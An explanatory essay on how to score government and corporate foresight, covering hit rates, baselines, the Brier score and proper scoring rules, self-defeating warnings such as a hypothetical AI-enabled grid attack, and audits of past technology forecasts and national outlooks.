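# How to score institutional foresight on AI when forecasts may shape their own outcomes

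## What foresight bodies produce and what it means to score them

Institutional foresight is the organised study of possible futures, carried out for people whose decisions have long-term consequences. A foresight body is an organisation, or a unit of one, that does this work, such as a planning office under a prime minister or a research institute attached to a science ministry. Scoring such a body means comparing what it published with what happened afterwards and putting a number on the match. Meteorologists have scored weather forecasts this way since the nineteenth century, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Foresight about technology and security is harder to score because its claims are often vague and cover decades, and because the people who read them may act in ways that change the outcome.

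Modern foresight grew out of military planning. *Foresight in governments* (Dreyer and Stang, 2013), a survey of 22 countries, traces it to the American armed forces in the Second World War and then to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US government created in the 1940s. RAND developed the Delphi survey, which puts the same questions to experts in two or more rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers. Japan began using Delphi surveys in the 1970s to plan its publicly funded research, and South Korea followed in the 1990s.

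The customers have different reasons for paying. Armed forces buy equipment that lasts for decades and want to anticipate the threats it will face. Research ministries want to know which technologies to back, and governments with expensive welfare systems want to target their spending better. Many also hope that foresight will offset politicians' focus on the next election. But Dreyer and Stang found that governments rarely treat the work as essential and often cut it when money is short, so foresight bodies have an interest in showing their value.

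### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has collected forecasts about every five years since 1971. For the twelfth round, NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) invited experts to judge some 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055, and to answer the same questions twice. It asked when each topic would become reality, how important it was, how Japan stood internationally and what the country should tackle first. Only the first answer is a forecast; no later event will show whether a topic was "important". According to Kurogi's *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2025), the survey's main purpose is to supply basic material for the government's science and innovation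 plans, but funding agencies, universities and companies also use the results.

A scenario describes what the future might be like, as the UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* puts it. Scenarios usually come in sets. The European Commission, for example, based its Energy Roadmap 2050 on several scenarios for energy in the coming decades and used them to recommend a strategy. At most one scenario in such a set can come true, but the others are not errors, because nobody claimed they would happen.

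A warning is a claim that something bad may happen unless someone acts. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* of a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The phrase comes from a scale on which British intelligence analysts assign each expression a fixed range of probabilities. The judgement assumed that defences would lag or stay the same. That assumption matters as much as the probability, because the NCSC writes such assessments to prompt defenders to improve.

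One document can contain more than one kind of claim. The same assessment calls fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" before 2027, which is an unconditional forecast. A scorer therefore has to classify the claims sentence by sentence, because the document's label is little help in telling them apart.

The sentences also have to be checkable. In *What is Foresight?*, the French foresight centre Futuribles asks that a conjecture about the future be reasoned, give some indication of its probability and be precise enough for someone to refute it when the period it covers ends. It separates these tests from its tests of the exercise itself, such as whether it had a client and whether the results were open at the start. A well-run exercise can still produce bad forecasts. The British warning about critical systems is weak on precision because it doesn't state how to measure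 "more vulnerable".

### Hits, misses and baselines

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that a checker judged to have come true. It can mislead, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an example from 1884. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 predictions of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were right. G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

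Gilbert's constant "no" is a baseline, a simple forecast to compare a forecaster's accuracy against. For technology, the baseline might be that a trend continues or that nothing changes. Finley had a lower hit rate than the baseline, but the baseline would have been useless to anyone in the path of a storm, because it predicted none of the 51 occasions with tornadoes. Finley predicted 28. The 23 that he did not predict are called missed events.

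The hit rate also depends on which forecasts are counted. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, so his hit rate for those forecasts alone was 28%. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group that has a broad guide to these measures, defines "hit rate" differently, as the share of actual events that the forecaster predicted. By that definition, Finley's hit rate was 28 out of 51, or 55%.

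### Scoring a probability

Hit rates need forecasts that are plainly right or wrong, and a careful forecaster will often say something like "70%". In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to score such statements. For a yes/no event, in the form that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives, the Brier score is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% loses (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says 50% loses 0.25 either way, and someone who is certain and mistaken loses 1.

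What troubled Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was that forecasters who know the scoring system start "playing the system". They publish whatever will score well instead of what they think. The remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score by stating their true belief. The Brier score is one, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q and publishes p. The loss to expect is

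q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster publishes. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by publishing what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for a published forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%.

Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. If the loss were the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Counting a forecast as correct whenever it falls on the right side of 50% has a milder fault. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes that method as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but 51% and 99% get the same score,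 so the method doesn't reward choosing carefully between them.

The proof takes q as fixed. The chance of rain is the same whatever the forecaster publishes, and for Brier's purposes that was true.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. In the 85 rain forecasts that Brier checked, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they had put it below 20%. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their highest probabilities were far too high. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, for example by giving the long-run average every day.

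A Brier score, like a hit rate, is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a smaller set of ten rain forecasts, the average loss was 0.095. (Brier's printed figure is 0.19 because his formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which are equal.) It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have given an average loss of 0.21, so the forecasters cut the baseline's loss by a little over half. That baseline used hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. A constant forecast of 20%, which Brier offered as a possible figure from climate records, would have had an average loss of 0.22.

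All of these scoring methods work on series of forecasts. David Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, mentions a common complaint that "probability forecasts are never wrong", which is fair for a single forecast between 0 and 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will take the loss of 0.49 three times in ten, when the event doesn't happen. Weather services avoid this problem because they forecast every day, but a body that studies rare disasters may issue only a few comparable forecasts in a decade.

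### What makes a forecast good

Accuracy is only part of what people want from a forecast. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, or how well it matches what the forecaster believes; quality, or how well it matches what happens; and value, or how much it benefits the decision-makers who use it. If an official believes a risk is 40% but publishes 70% to get a minister's attention, the forecast is inconsistent whatever happens next, but it may still be valuable to the minister.

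A high-quality forecast can have little value. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very likely to be right but helps almost nobody. Value also depends on the user. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) considers a person who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, and who should do so when the probability of the event is greater than C/L. A 30% forecast justifies protection that costs a tenth of the loss, but not protection that costs half of it. The same forecast, with the same Brier score, is therefore worth different amounts to the two users. Murphy noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises.

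"Forecasts possess no intrinsic value," Murphy wrote, as quoted by Palmer and Richardson; they gain it by influencing decisions. But influence differs from value, because a forecast can lead people to do something foolish, and it also differs from accuracy. In 2003 Goldman Sachs forecast that by 2050 the combined economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China would be larger than those of six leading rich countries. Ten years later, Dreyer and Stang judged it probably the most influential global forecast of the decade and thought it had even contributed to the creation of the BRICS group of states. They could study its influence through what governments discussed and did, but the forecast still had 37 years to run, so no one could yet judge its accuracy.

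In weather forecasting, Murphy's field, people can act on a forecast without changing whether it comes true. A commuter who takes an umbrella avoids getting wet but has no effect on the rain. By contrast, many of the decisions that foresight bodies hope to influence are attempts to prevent what those bodies have forecast.

### The power-grid warning

Suppose a national agency reports a 70% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack on the country's power grid within five years. The government responds by tightening security across the grid. If no attack comes in those five years, was the agency wrong?

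Its hit rate is zero out of one, and its Brier score is 0.49. Both numbers are the same in each of the following situations, whose probabilities are also invented.

| Situation | Chance of attack under the old security | Chance under the new security | Chance of five years without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound warning, effective security | 70% | 10% | 90% |
| Exaggerated warning | 10% | 5% | 95% |
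| Sound warning, weak security, good luck | 70% | 65% | 35% |

Most people would call the agency wrong if it had exaggerated, and would thank it if the warning was sound and the security worked. The quiet years are some evidence against the good-luck explanation, but they hardly help to choose between the other two, because an observer should expect quiet with 90% probability under one and 95% under the other. Those two explanations differ in how high the risk was under the old security, which nobody could observe after the government acted.

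A longer record does not solve the problem. Suppose the agency issues ten such warnings, all sound. If governments ignore them all, about seven attacks follow and the hit rate is about 70%. If governments heed them all and cut each risk to 10%, about one attack follows and the hit rate is about 10%. The agency would therefore score better when its warnings had no effect. Heeded warnings would also make its calibration look worse, because events it put at 70% would happen about 10% of the time.

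Part of the problem is that the agency's forecast was ambiguous. "A 70% chance within five years" could mean the chance if security stays as it is, or the chance given whatever the government does. If the agency meant the first, its forecast was about a situation that never arose. If it meant the second, it should have allowed for the government's reaction, and 70% was a poor forecast because effective security followed. The NCSC avoided this ambiguity by stating its assumption about defences.

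Publishing a self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely. The grid forecast is self-defeating in every row of the table, including the row where the agency exaggerated, so the label doesn't prove that a warning was sound. Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast, which the sociologist Robert Merton made famous, makes the predicted event more likely. The agency's report would have been self-fulfilling if it had drawn attackers to a weakness they had not noticed, and had done so faster than the government could repair it.

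## Hit rates of past technology forecasts

Several teams have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. The hit rates they found range from 14% to 89%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the spread comes from how the graders scored the forecasts, such as whether they counted a technology that arrived ten years early as a hit.

### Turning a report into a list of claims

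Old reports rarely come with a list of checkable forecasts, so the grader has to make one. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, describes this process in unusual detail. The consultancy Bryce Space and Technology did the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy chose 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000. One only cited other people's forecasts, and the team extracted 769 statements from the other 16. It kept a statement only if it had a time frame of at least ten years that had since run out, an identifiable forecasting method and wording specific enough to check. All but eight of the statements met these criteria.

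The team then looked for evidence of what had happened, from two independent sources if possible. It verified 435 statements, or 57% of those that had passed, and left out the rest because time was short or the evidence was thin. The omitted 43% may have been accurate less often, because it is harder to find evidence that a technology never appeared than to find product pages and news stories about one that exists.

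Graders need to interpret vague words consistently. Mullins's team kept a lexicon that gave common vague expressions a standard meaning, along with rules for awkward cases. For example, when one report predicted that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000, the team judged the forecast in 2000, not at the midpoint. The analysts also rated how much interpretation each forecast needed on a five-point scale. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study from the same group, found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often. A government foresight body's score therefore depends more than most on how the grader read the text.

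Rewording a forecast can change what it claims. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Many were conditional, along the lines of "X may be available by 2020 if research on Z goes well". Kott and Perconti shortened these to "X will be available by 2020". If the research stalled, the new wording penalized forecasters for something they had not claimed, and if X appeared, it gave them full credit for having said only that it might. A grader who keeps the condition needs a different scoring method, because the forecast applies only if the research succeeds.

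Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and technologies too sensitive to check in open literature. They kept only statements about ground warfare, merged similar ones and ended up with 81. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a 1991 adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer. Some of the forecasts contradict each other. Peters imagined an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. A pooled hit rate averages over that disagreement, but a planner in 2000 would have needed to know which forecast to believe.

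### Asking experts whether it happened

Often no official statistic settles whether a technology has arrived, so graders ask experts. The best-known list graded this way comes from *The Year 2000* (1967). In it, Herman Kahn, co-founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all 100.

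*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored the book's forecasts. Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") one that still might. A 4 was "Oops" and a 5 was "What?", short for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. Among the best-rated were pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

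This scale mixes up whether something happened with how impressive it was to predict it. Suppose four judges give a forecast a 1 and four give it a 3. The average is 2, so the forecast counts as accurate although half the panel thinks the thing hasn't happened. If five judges give it a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast counts as inaccurate, although most of the panel thinks the thing has happened. Muehlhauser points out that averaging such ranks is technically improper but doubts that doing so changed the overall picture. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had occurred. They disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

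About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the gap to computing steadily getting more capable and cheaper, a trend that was already obvious in 1967. Kott and Perconti found a similar split. Their 38 statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. So a list with more computing forecasts will tend to have a higher hit rate, even if its writers are no more skilled.

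### Whether the date has to be right

Most technology forecasts name a year, and a strict grader would require the event to happen in that year. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the horizon, the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for an event in 2000 would count as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of the longer-range ones did.

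The research was for the US Department of Defense. The original project verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). In 2012 Mullins extended the work to 1,055 forecasts and again found that short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion.

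Long-range forecasts missed more often even though they were allowed a wider margin of error, which grew from a year and a half either side for a five-year forecast to six years either side for a twenty-year one. But when Mullins repeated the exercise in 2018 with forecasts of ten years or more, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology, no time frame was more accurate than another. The steep drop that Fye and colleagues found may therefore be specific to technology, or to the move from short to long horizons.

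Fye and colleagues found that asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events had occurred, while quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The best method in their data set therefore depends on whether the scoring counts timing.

Insisting on the date can also give strange results. Luke Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that the study was hard to learn from. One reason, given in his notes, is that the graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 report predicted which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations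 already had them in 1972. A 1978 report predicted that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the share had reached 55% in 1985, and the 30% rule accepted no date before mid-1986, so the forecast failed.

Some forecasts have no first date, such as one in the study that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000. The graders often recorded a timing error of zero for such forecasts, which makes them look perfectly timed.

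### Whether it is enough that the technology exists

Kott and Perconti checked whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020. They counted a forecast as entirely true if a complete system had passed its qualification tests (level 8 of 9 on the Pentagon's scale of technology readiness), was on sale commercially, or was in experimental use. A system that had existed since 2003 counted the same as one that appeared in 2019. They didn't require wide adoption because they wanted to grade the forecast of the technology separately from the politics, and armed forces often wait for a military need before they field a new weapon.

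Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the statements. Each graded only those within their own expertise, so each statement had between four and ten graders. They could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true", but most grades were 0 or 1. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave extra weight to the people who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

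The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti counted 66 of the 81 statements (81%) as at least half true, and 72 (89%) as pointing to an area of research that had made significant progress and was still active. Their statistical tests imply that 59 statements (73%) were more than half true.

The 89% is the least convincing of these numbers. A weapon that engineers had worked on for 25 years without finishing could count as a success, and so could one that got its funding partly because forecasters had named it. All ten judges worked for an army that uses such forecasts to plan its research, and Kott and Perconti concluded that long-term forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. The grades may be right, but a panel from outside the army would have made them more persuasive. The paper also appeared two years before the deadline, so a few technologies may have arrived too late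 to count.

### Partial credit in Japan's Delphi surveys

Japan has the longest record, with surveys that have asked experts about hundreds of technologies since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes an audit of the first five surveys, which covered more than 4,000 topics. Expert panels sorted the topics into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". Yokoo reports that about 70% were fully or partially realized.

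The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the breakdown for each survey about 20 years after it took place.

| Survey | Year of grading | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
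| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The headline hit rate of around 70% falls to between 10% and 28% if only forecasts that were fully realised count as hits.

The topics changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% doesn't prove that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. Topics about a technology coming into widespread use rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth, and the institute notes that panels find these hard to grade and often settle on "partially realised". The experts had expected about a quarter of the first survey's topics to come true fairly soon, but under 2% of the fifth's. The fifth survey also looked ahead to 2020, so some of its topics were not yet due when the panels graded them in 2009.

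"Partially realised" is a broad category. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, all of them only partially. In 2009, for instance, the panel gave partial credit for AI that mimics the brain's thought process and for clarifying the link between thought and the activity of neurons, a judgement that would have surprised many neuroscientists.

The panels could be strict about wording, however. In 1992 the experts expected that by 2004 an international network based on ISDN, a standard for sending data over telephone lines, would reach almost every country. The internet achieved this instead, so the topic counts as unrealised, with "advent of alternative technology" as the reason. Topics that described a service without naming the technology, such as booking hotels over a worldwide network, did well. Yokoo adds that the surveys sometimes listed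 incompatible technologies as alternatives, so not all of them could have succeeded.

The audit did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because the year a technology was realised is often hard to determine. A topic that the experts expected in 1985 could arrive in 2005 and still count. This makes later audits more favourable than earlier ones. Yokoo found that the share of fully realised topics rises with time, although the unrealised share, about 30%, hardly shrinks.

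A newer audit, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), assessed 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, which date from the 1990s. Researchers first searched press releases and news articles, then sent experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not settle, and finally took the results to panels and interviews. About 70% of the topics were at least partially realised. That matches the older headline figure, but the two figures measure different things. From the fifth survey, the researchers included only 147 topics that the previous audit had judged unrealised, which made the set harder. They also counted a topic with an unclear definition as partially realised if it had come true to some extent, which could favour vague forecasts.

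### Are the forecasters too optimistic?

Experts in the Japanese surveys repeatedly postponed some of their forecasts. For three decades, they predicted that a practical way to stop cancer from spreading through the body was roughly 15 years away. In 1977 they expected it by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, depending on which group of experts answered, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009, they expected to have the technique by 2023 and to use it widely in hospitals by 2032. Brandes (2009) also found optimism among the experts in Britain's Delphi survey.

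But Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. Part of the conflict may come from how timing error is measured. Mullins uses the difference between the predicted date and the date the event occurred. An event that still hasn't happened has no such date, so the average can leave out the most overoptimistic forecasts.

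Yokoo also reports that 20–30% of the topics experts had expected to come true after the audit date had already done so by then, at least partially. In the life sciences, 29 out of 46 had. Yokoo suspects that experts predicted long waits in biology almost by habit. Forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about some problems and too pessimistic about others, which a single figure for "optimism" would hide.

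### Why 14% and 76% can both be right

Kott and Perconti describe their 0.76 as far higher than the 0.14 that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two studies measured different things. Suppose that in 2000 four reports each predict a different army robot for 2020, and that each robot is meant to scout and carry the wounded. The table shows how each audit's rules would score four invented outcomes if the army and Japanese graders assessed them in 2020.

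| What happens | Within 30% of the horizon (2014–2026) | Exists by 2020, with partial credit | Japanese grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully in 2009 | Miss | 1 | Fully realised |
| Works fully in 2018 | Hit | 1 | Fully realised |
| Works fully in 2024 | Hit | 0 | Not realised |
| Only scouts, from 2016 on | Miss | 0.5 | Partially realised |
| **Resulting score** | **50%** | **63%** | **75%** |

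Each column uses the same forecasts and events. The gap between the scores would be wider if the set had more early arrivals and partial successes. For example, if two of the four robots had worked fully in 2009 and the other two could only scout, the 30% rule would give a score of zero and the Japanese headline figure would be 100%.

The studies also used different forecasts. Fye and colleagues removed horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14% applies to forecasts for roughly 11 to 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti's forecasts were made 20 to almost 30 years ahead, so the two ranges barely overlap. Nearly half of Kott and Perconti's statements were about information technology, where long-range forecasts tend to do well. Their sample also included only fairly specific forecasts about technology in 2020, which may favour writers who knew their subject.

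No single number here is the true hit rate, because the relevant one depends on the decision being made. An army ordering equipment for a particular year needs to know whether it will be ready by then, so the 14% is the more relevant warning. A research manager choosing what to study for the next 20 years can accept a technology that comes early, so Kott and Perconti's figure is closer to what that person needs. Both need to know the grading rule, since a hit rate means very little without it.

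### Confidence, baselines and missed events

There is much we can't learn from a hit rate, even one with clear rules. Muehlhauser lists seven obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts. The forecasts are often too imprecise to judge, and the evidence for checking them can be missing. Forecasters rarely give their confidence in numbers, there is usually no baseline, and the incentives to be accurate are weak or unclear. Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others, and it's hard to know whether the lessons apply to today's forecasts.

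Some forecasts are too vague to score without first deciding what they mean. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. One remedy is to name a judge in advance. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, one question was whether anyone would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Its terms named two people to decide what counted as convincing, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. The drawback is that forecasters must then partly predict what the judges will think, but the question will get an answer.

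Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000 itself, and it was not obvious what counts as a city.

A 45% hit rate is poor for a forecaster who was nearly certain but respectable for one who said "about even". Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of their estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen by 2000. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they describe as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the innovations on the main list should each be above 83%.

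If Kahn and Wiener had put 92.5% on every item and 45 came true, their average Brier score would have been about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They may have meant only that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65% or more, but even 65% on every item would have scored 0.29, still worse than 50%. The strongest defence is that they didn't think they were forecasting, since they wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser finds this hard to reconcile with the book's hundreds of statements that look like predictions.

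A baseline would show how hard the forecasts were. Nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1967 which of the 100 innovations they expected, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than a well-informed reader would have. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find these comparisons convincing, partly because they treat every forecast as a guess about timing. Kott and Perconti describe a rare case with a more natural baseline. In 1981 a group considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

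It is also hard to say why some forecasts did better. Quantitative methods did better in the study by Fye and colleagues, but they require good data, and subjects with good data may be easier to predict by any method. An experiment could separate the effect of the method from the ease of the subject by randomly assigning methods to the same questions. None of the audits of old reports could do this, because the forecasters had chosen their own methods decades earlier.

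Muehlhauser found that no one connected with even the most prominent long-range studies had ever checked their forecasts. Japan is an exception, since the institute that runs the surveys also organises the audits. Experts may take more care if they expect someone to look up their answers in 20 years, though many will have retired by then.

The best evidence from forecasters who knew they would be checked comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He asked experts precise political and economic questions and collected probabilities, so his work avoids most of the problems on Muehlhauser's list. In the scores he published in 2005, accuracy was only modestly lower on longer forecasts, although people often cite his work to show that it falls toward chance after five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two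 years and about 16 on longer ones. Their ability to tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't declined more, but still modestly. Most of the "long-term" forecasts covered only three to five years, so we can't tell from them how accurate experts are 20 years out.

The audits of old forecasts all started from lists of things that people had predicted, so none counted the important technologies that nobody had predicted. For a foresight body, this may be the most serious gap. Kott and Perconti call it a profound limitation and warn that a country could face a "catastrophic surprise" from a weapon it had failed to foresee. Yokoo sees a similar weakness in Delphi surveys, because they report the middle of the experts' answers and can hide the views of a minority who see something coming. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Shortly before, experts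 in the sixth Japanese survey had estimated that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Because cloning was on the survey's list, an auditor could see how late the estimate was. To count the important technologies missing from the list, someone would have to draw up a separate list of what turned out to matter, without looking at the forecasts first.

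## Broad outlooks by governments and companies, checked decades later

Broad outlooks are harder to check than a list of predicted devices. They describe how a whole country or the world might develop, with growth, energy, migration and war all affecting one another. Some of their claims are numbers that anyone can look up later, but others are about which problems will matter, and a checker has to decide what would count as getting that right.

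### The Netherlands in 2000, seen from 1977

In 1977 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent think tank that advises the Dutch government, published an outlook called *The next twenty-five years*. Experts wrote background studies for it on subjects ranging from education and crime to energy and climate. A quarter-century later, *The future revisited* (van der Duin, Hazeu and colleagues, 2005) compared these studies with what had happened. Two of the four reviewers worked at the council.

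The council had first hoped to build a single model of Dutch society, but the variables had too many connections. It settled for a "surprise-free" picture, which assumed that existing developments would continue, and split it into two variants. Economic growth continued in variant A and gradually stopped in variant B. Variant B drew heavily on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome which warned that growth would stop if policies did not change. The council meant the two variants as the upper and lower limits of what was plausible.

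The reviewers call the growth estimates "quite respectable", with the economy ending up closer to variant A. The oil price forecast was far too high. The reviewers suspect the forecasters were so impressed by the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, that they forgot people respond to high prices by finding new sources of energy and using less. Energy use was also lower than predicted.

The council's forecast of the population in 2000 was about 10% too low, and this error affected other forecasts. It lowered the forecasts of total travel, which made variant B's underestimate larger and variant A's overestimate smaller than they would have been with the correct population.

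Actual travel was about midway between the two variants, so they were right as a range, though each was wrong as a separate forecast. A narrow range deserves more credit, because a council can always be right by setting its limits far enough apart. The reviewers didn't score the ranges in this way or compare the forecasts with a baseline, so "respectable" is only their opinion.

### Choosing the topics is a forecast too

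The reviewers credit the council with putting climate change on the Dutch agenda in 1977, although its study did not yet connect the climate with energy and food production. The credit is for picking the right subject, which they call a "meta-forecast". For example, before asking how people will spend their leisure time in 25 years, a foresight body should ask whether leisure will be an important issue by then.

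By this test the council did fairly well. Van der Duin and colleagues thought that technology, migration and security would each deserve a separate study in a new outlook, and they doubted that citizens' participation and social services would still rank as high. The healthcare study considered the size of the future population but not its age. Still, the reviewers found it hard to name a modern theme missing from the list, partly because some titles were as broad as "Mass media, information and communication". Such a title could cover almost anything, so a scorer should check what the study predicted.

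A scorer should also limit the number of topics a foresight body can list. Otherwise the body could get a perfect score by listing everything, just as a forecaster who predicted tornadoes every day would never miss one.

Topics also differ in how far ahead anyone can usefully look. The council looked 25 years ahead on every topic, although communications change faster than energy systems. The reviewers thought 10 to 20 years would often be more useful for policy.

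### Companies rarely publish theirs

Companies also pay for broad outlooks but usually keep them private, so the public record is very thin. One exception is *2025*, a 1997 book of scenarios by the futurists Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines, which grew out of work for corporate sponsors. Its target year has passed, so anyone can now check it. Futurists who grade their own old work have an interest in a good result, and they must decide which vague passages count as forecasts. Selection is a more serious problem, because a company has little reason to release an outlook that embarrasses it. Researchers could check ExxonMobil's internal climate projections only after the documents became public.

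### Global Trends and the defence that it was only exploring

The National Intelligence Council is a group of analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies. In 1997 it began a public series called Global Trends, which looks 15 to 20 years ahead and has a new edition every four or five years. ODNI's *Global Trends* page says the goal "is not to offer a specific prediction of the world" but to help people prepare for a range of possible futures. In the 2040 edition, the council added that its authors had considered how they could be wrong, and that the report was not the agreed view of the intelligence agencies.

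If the authors were exploring possibilities, a hit rate is the wrong measure, but praise for the series is also hard to assess. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an article defending the series, credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. The pandemic warning looks prescient after Covid-19, but nobody could have called it wrong if no pandemic had come. An analyst who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 60% can both write "possible".

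Saying that a report explores possible futures rather than predicting them is a weaker defence when the report misses events. If a report is meant to prepare readers for a range of futures and something important happens outside that range, it has failed by its own standard. A checker could therefore score Global Trends on missed events even where it made no predictions.

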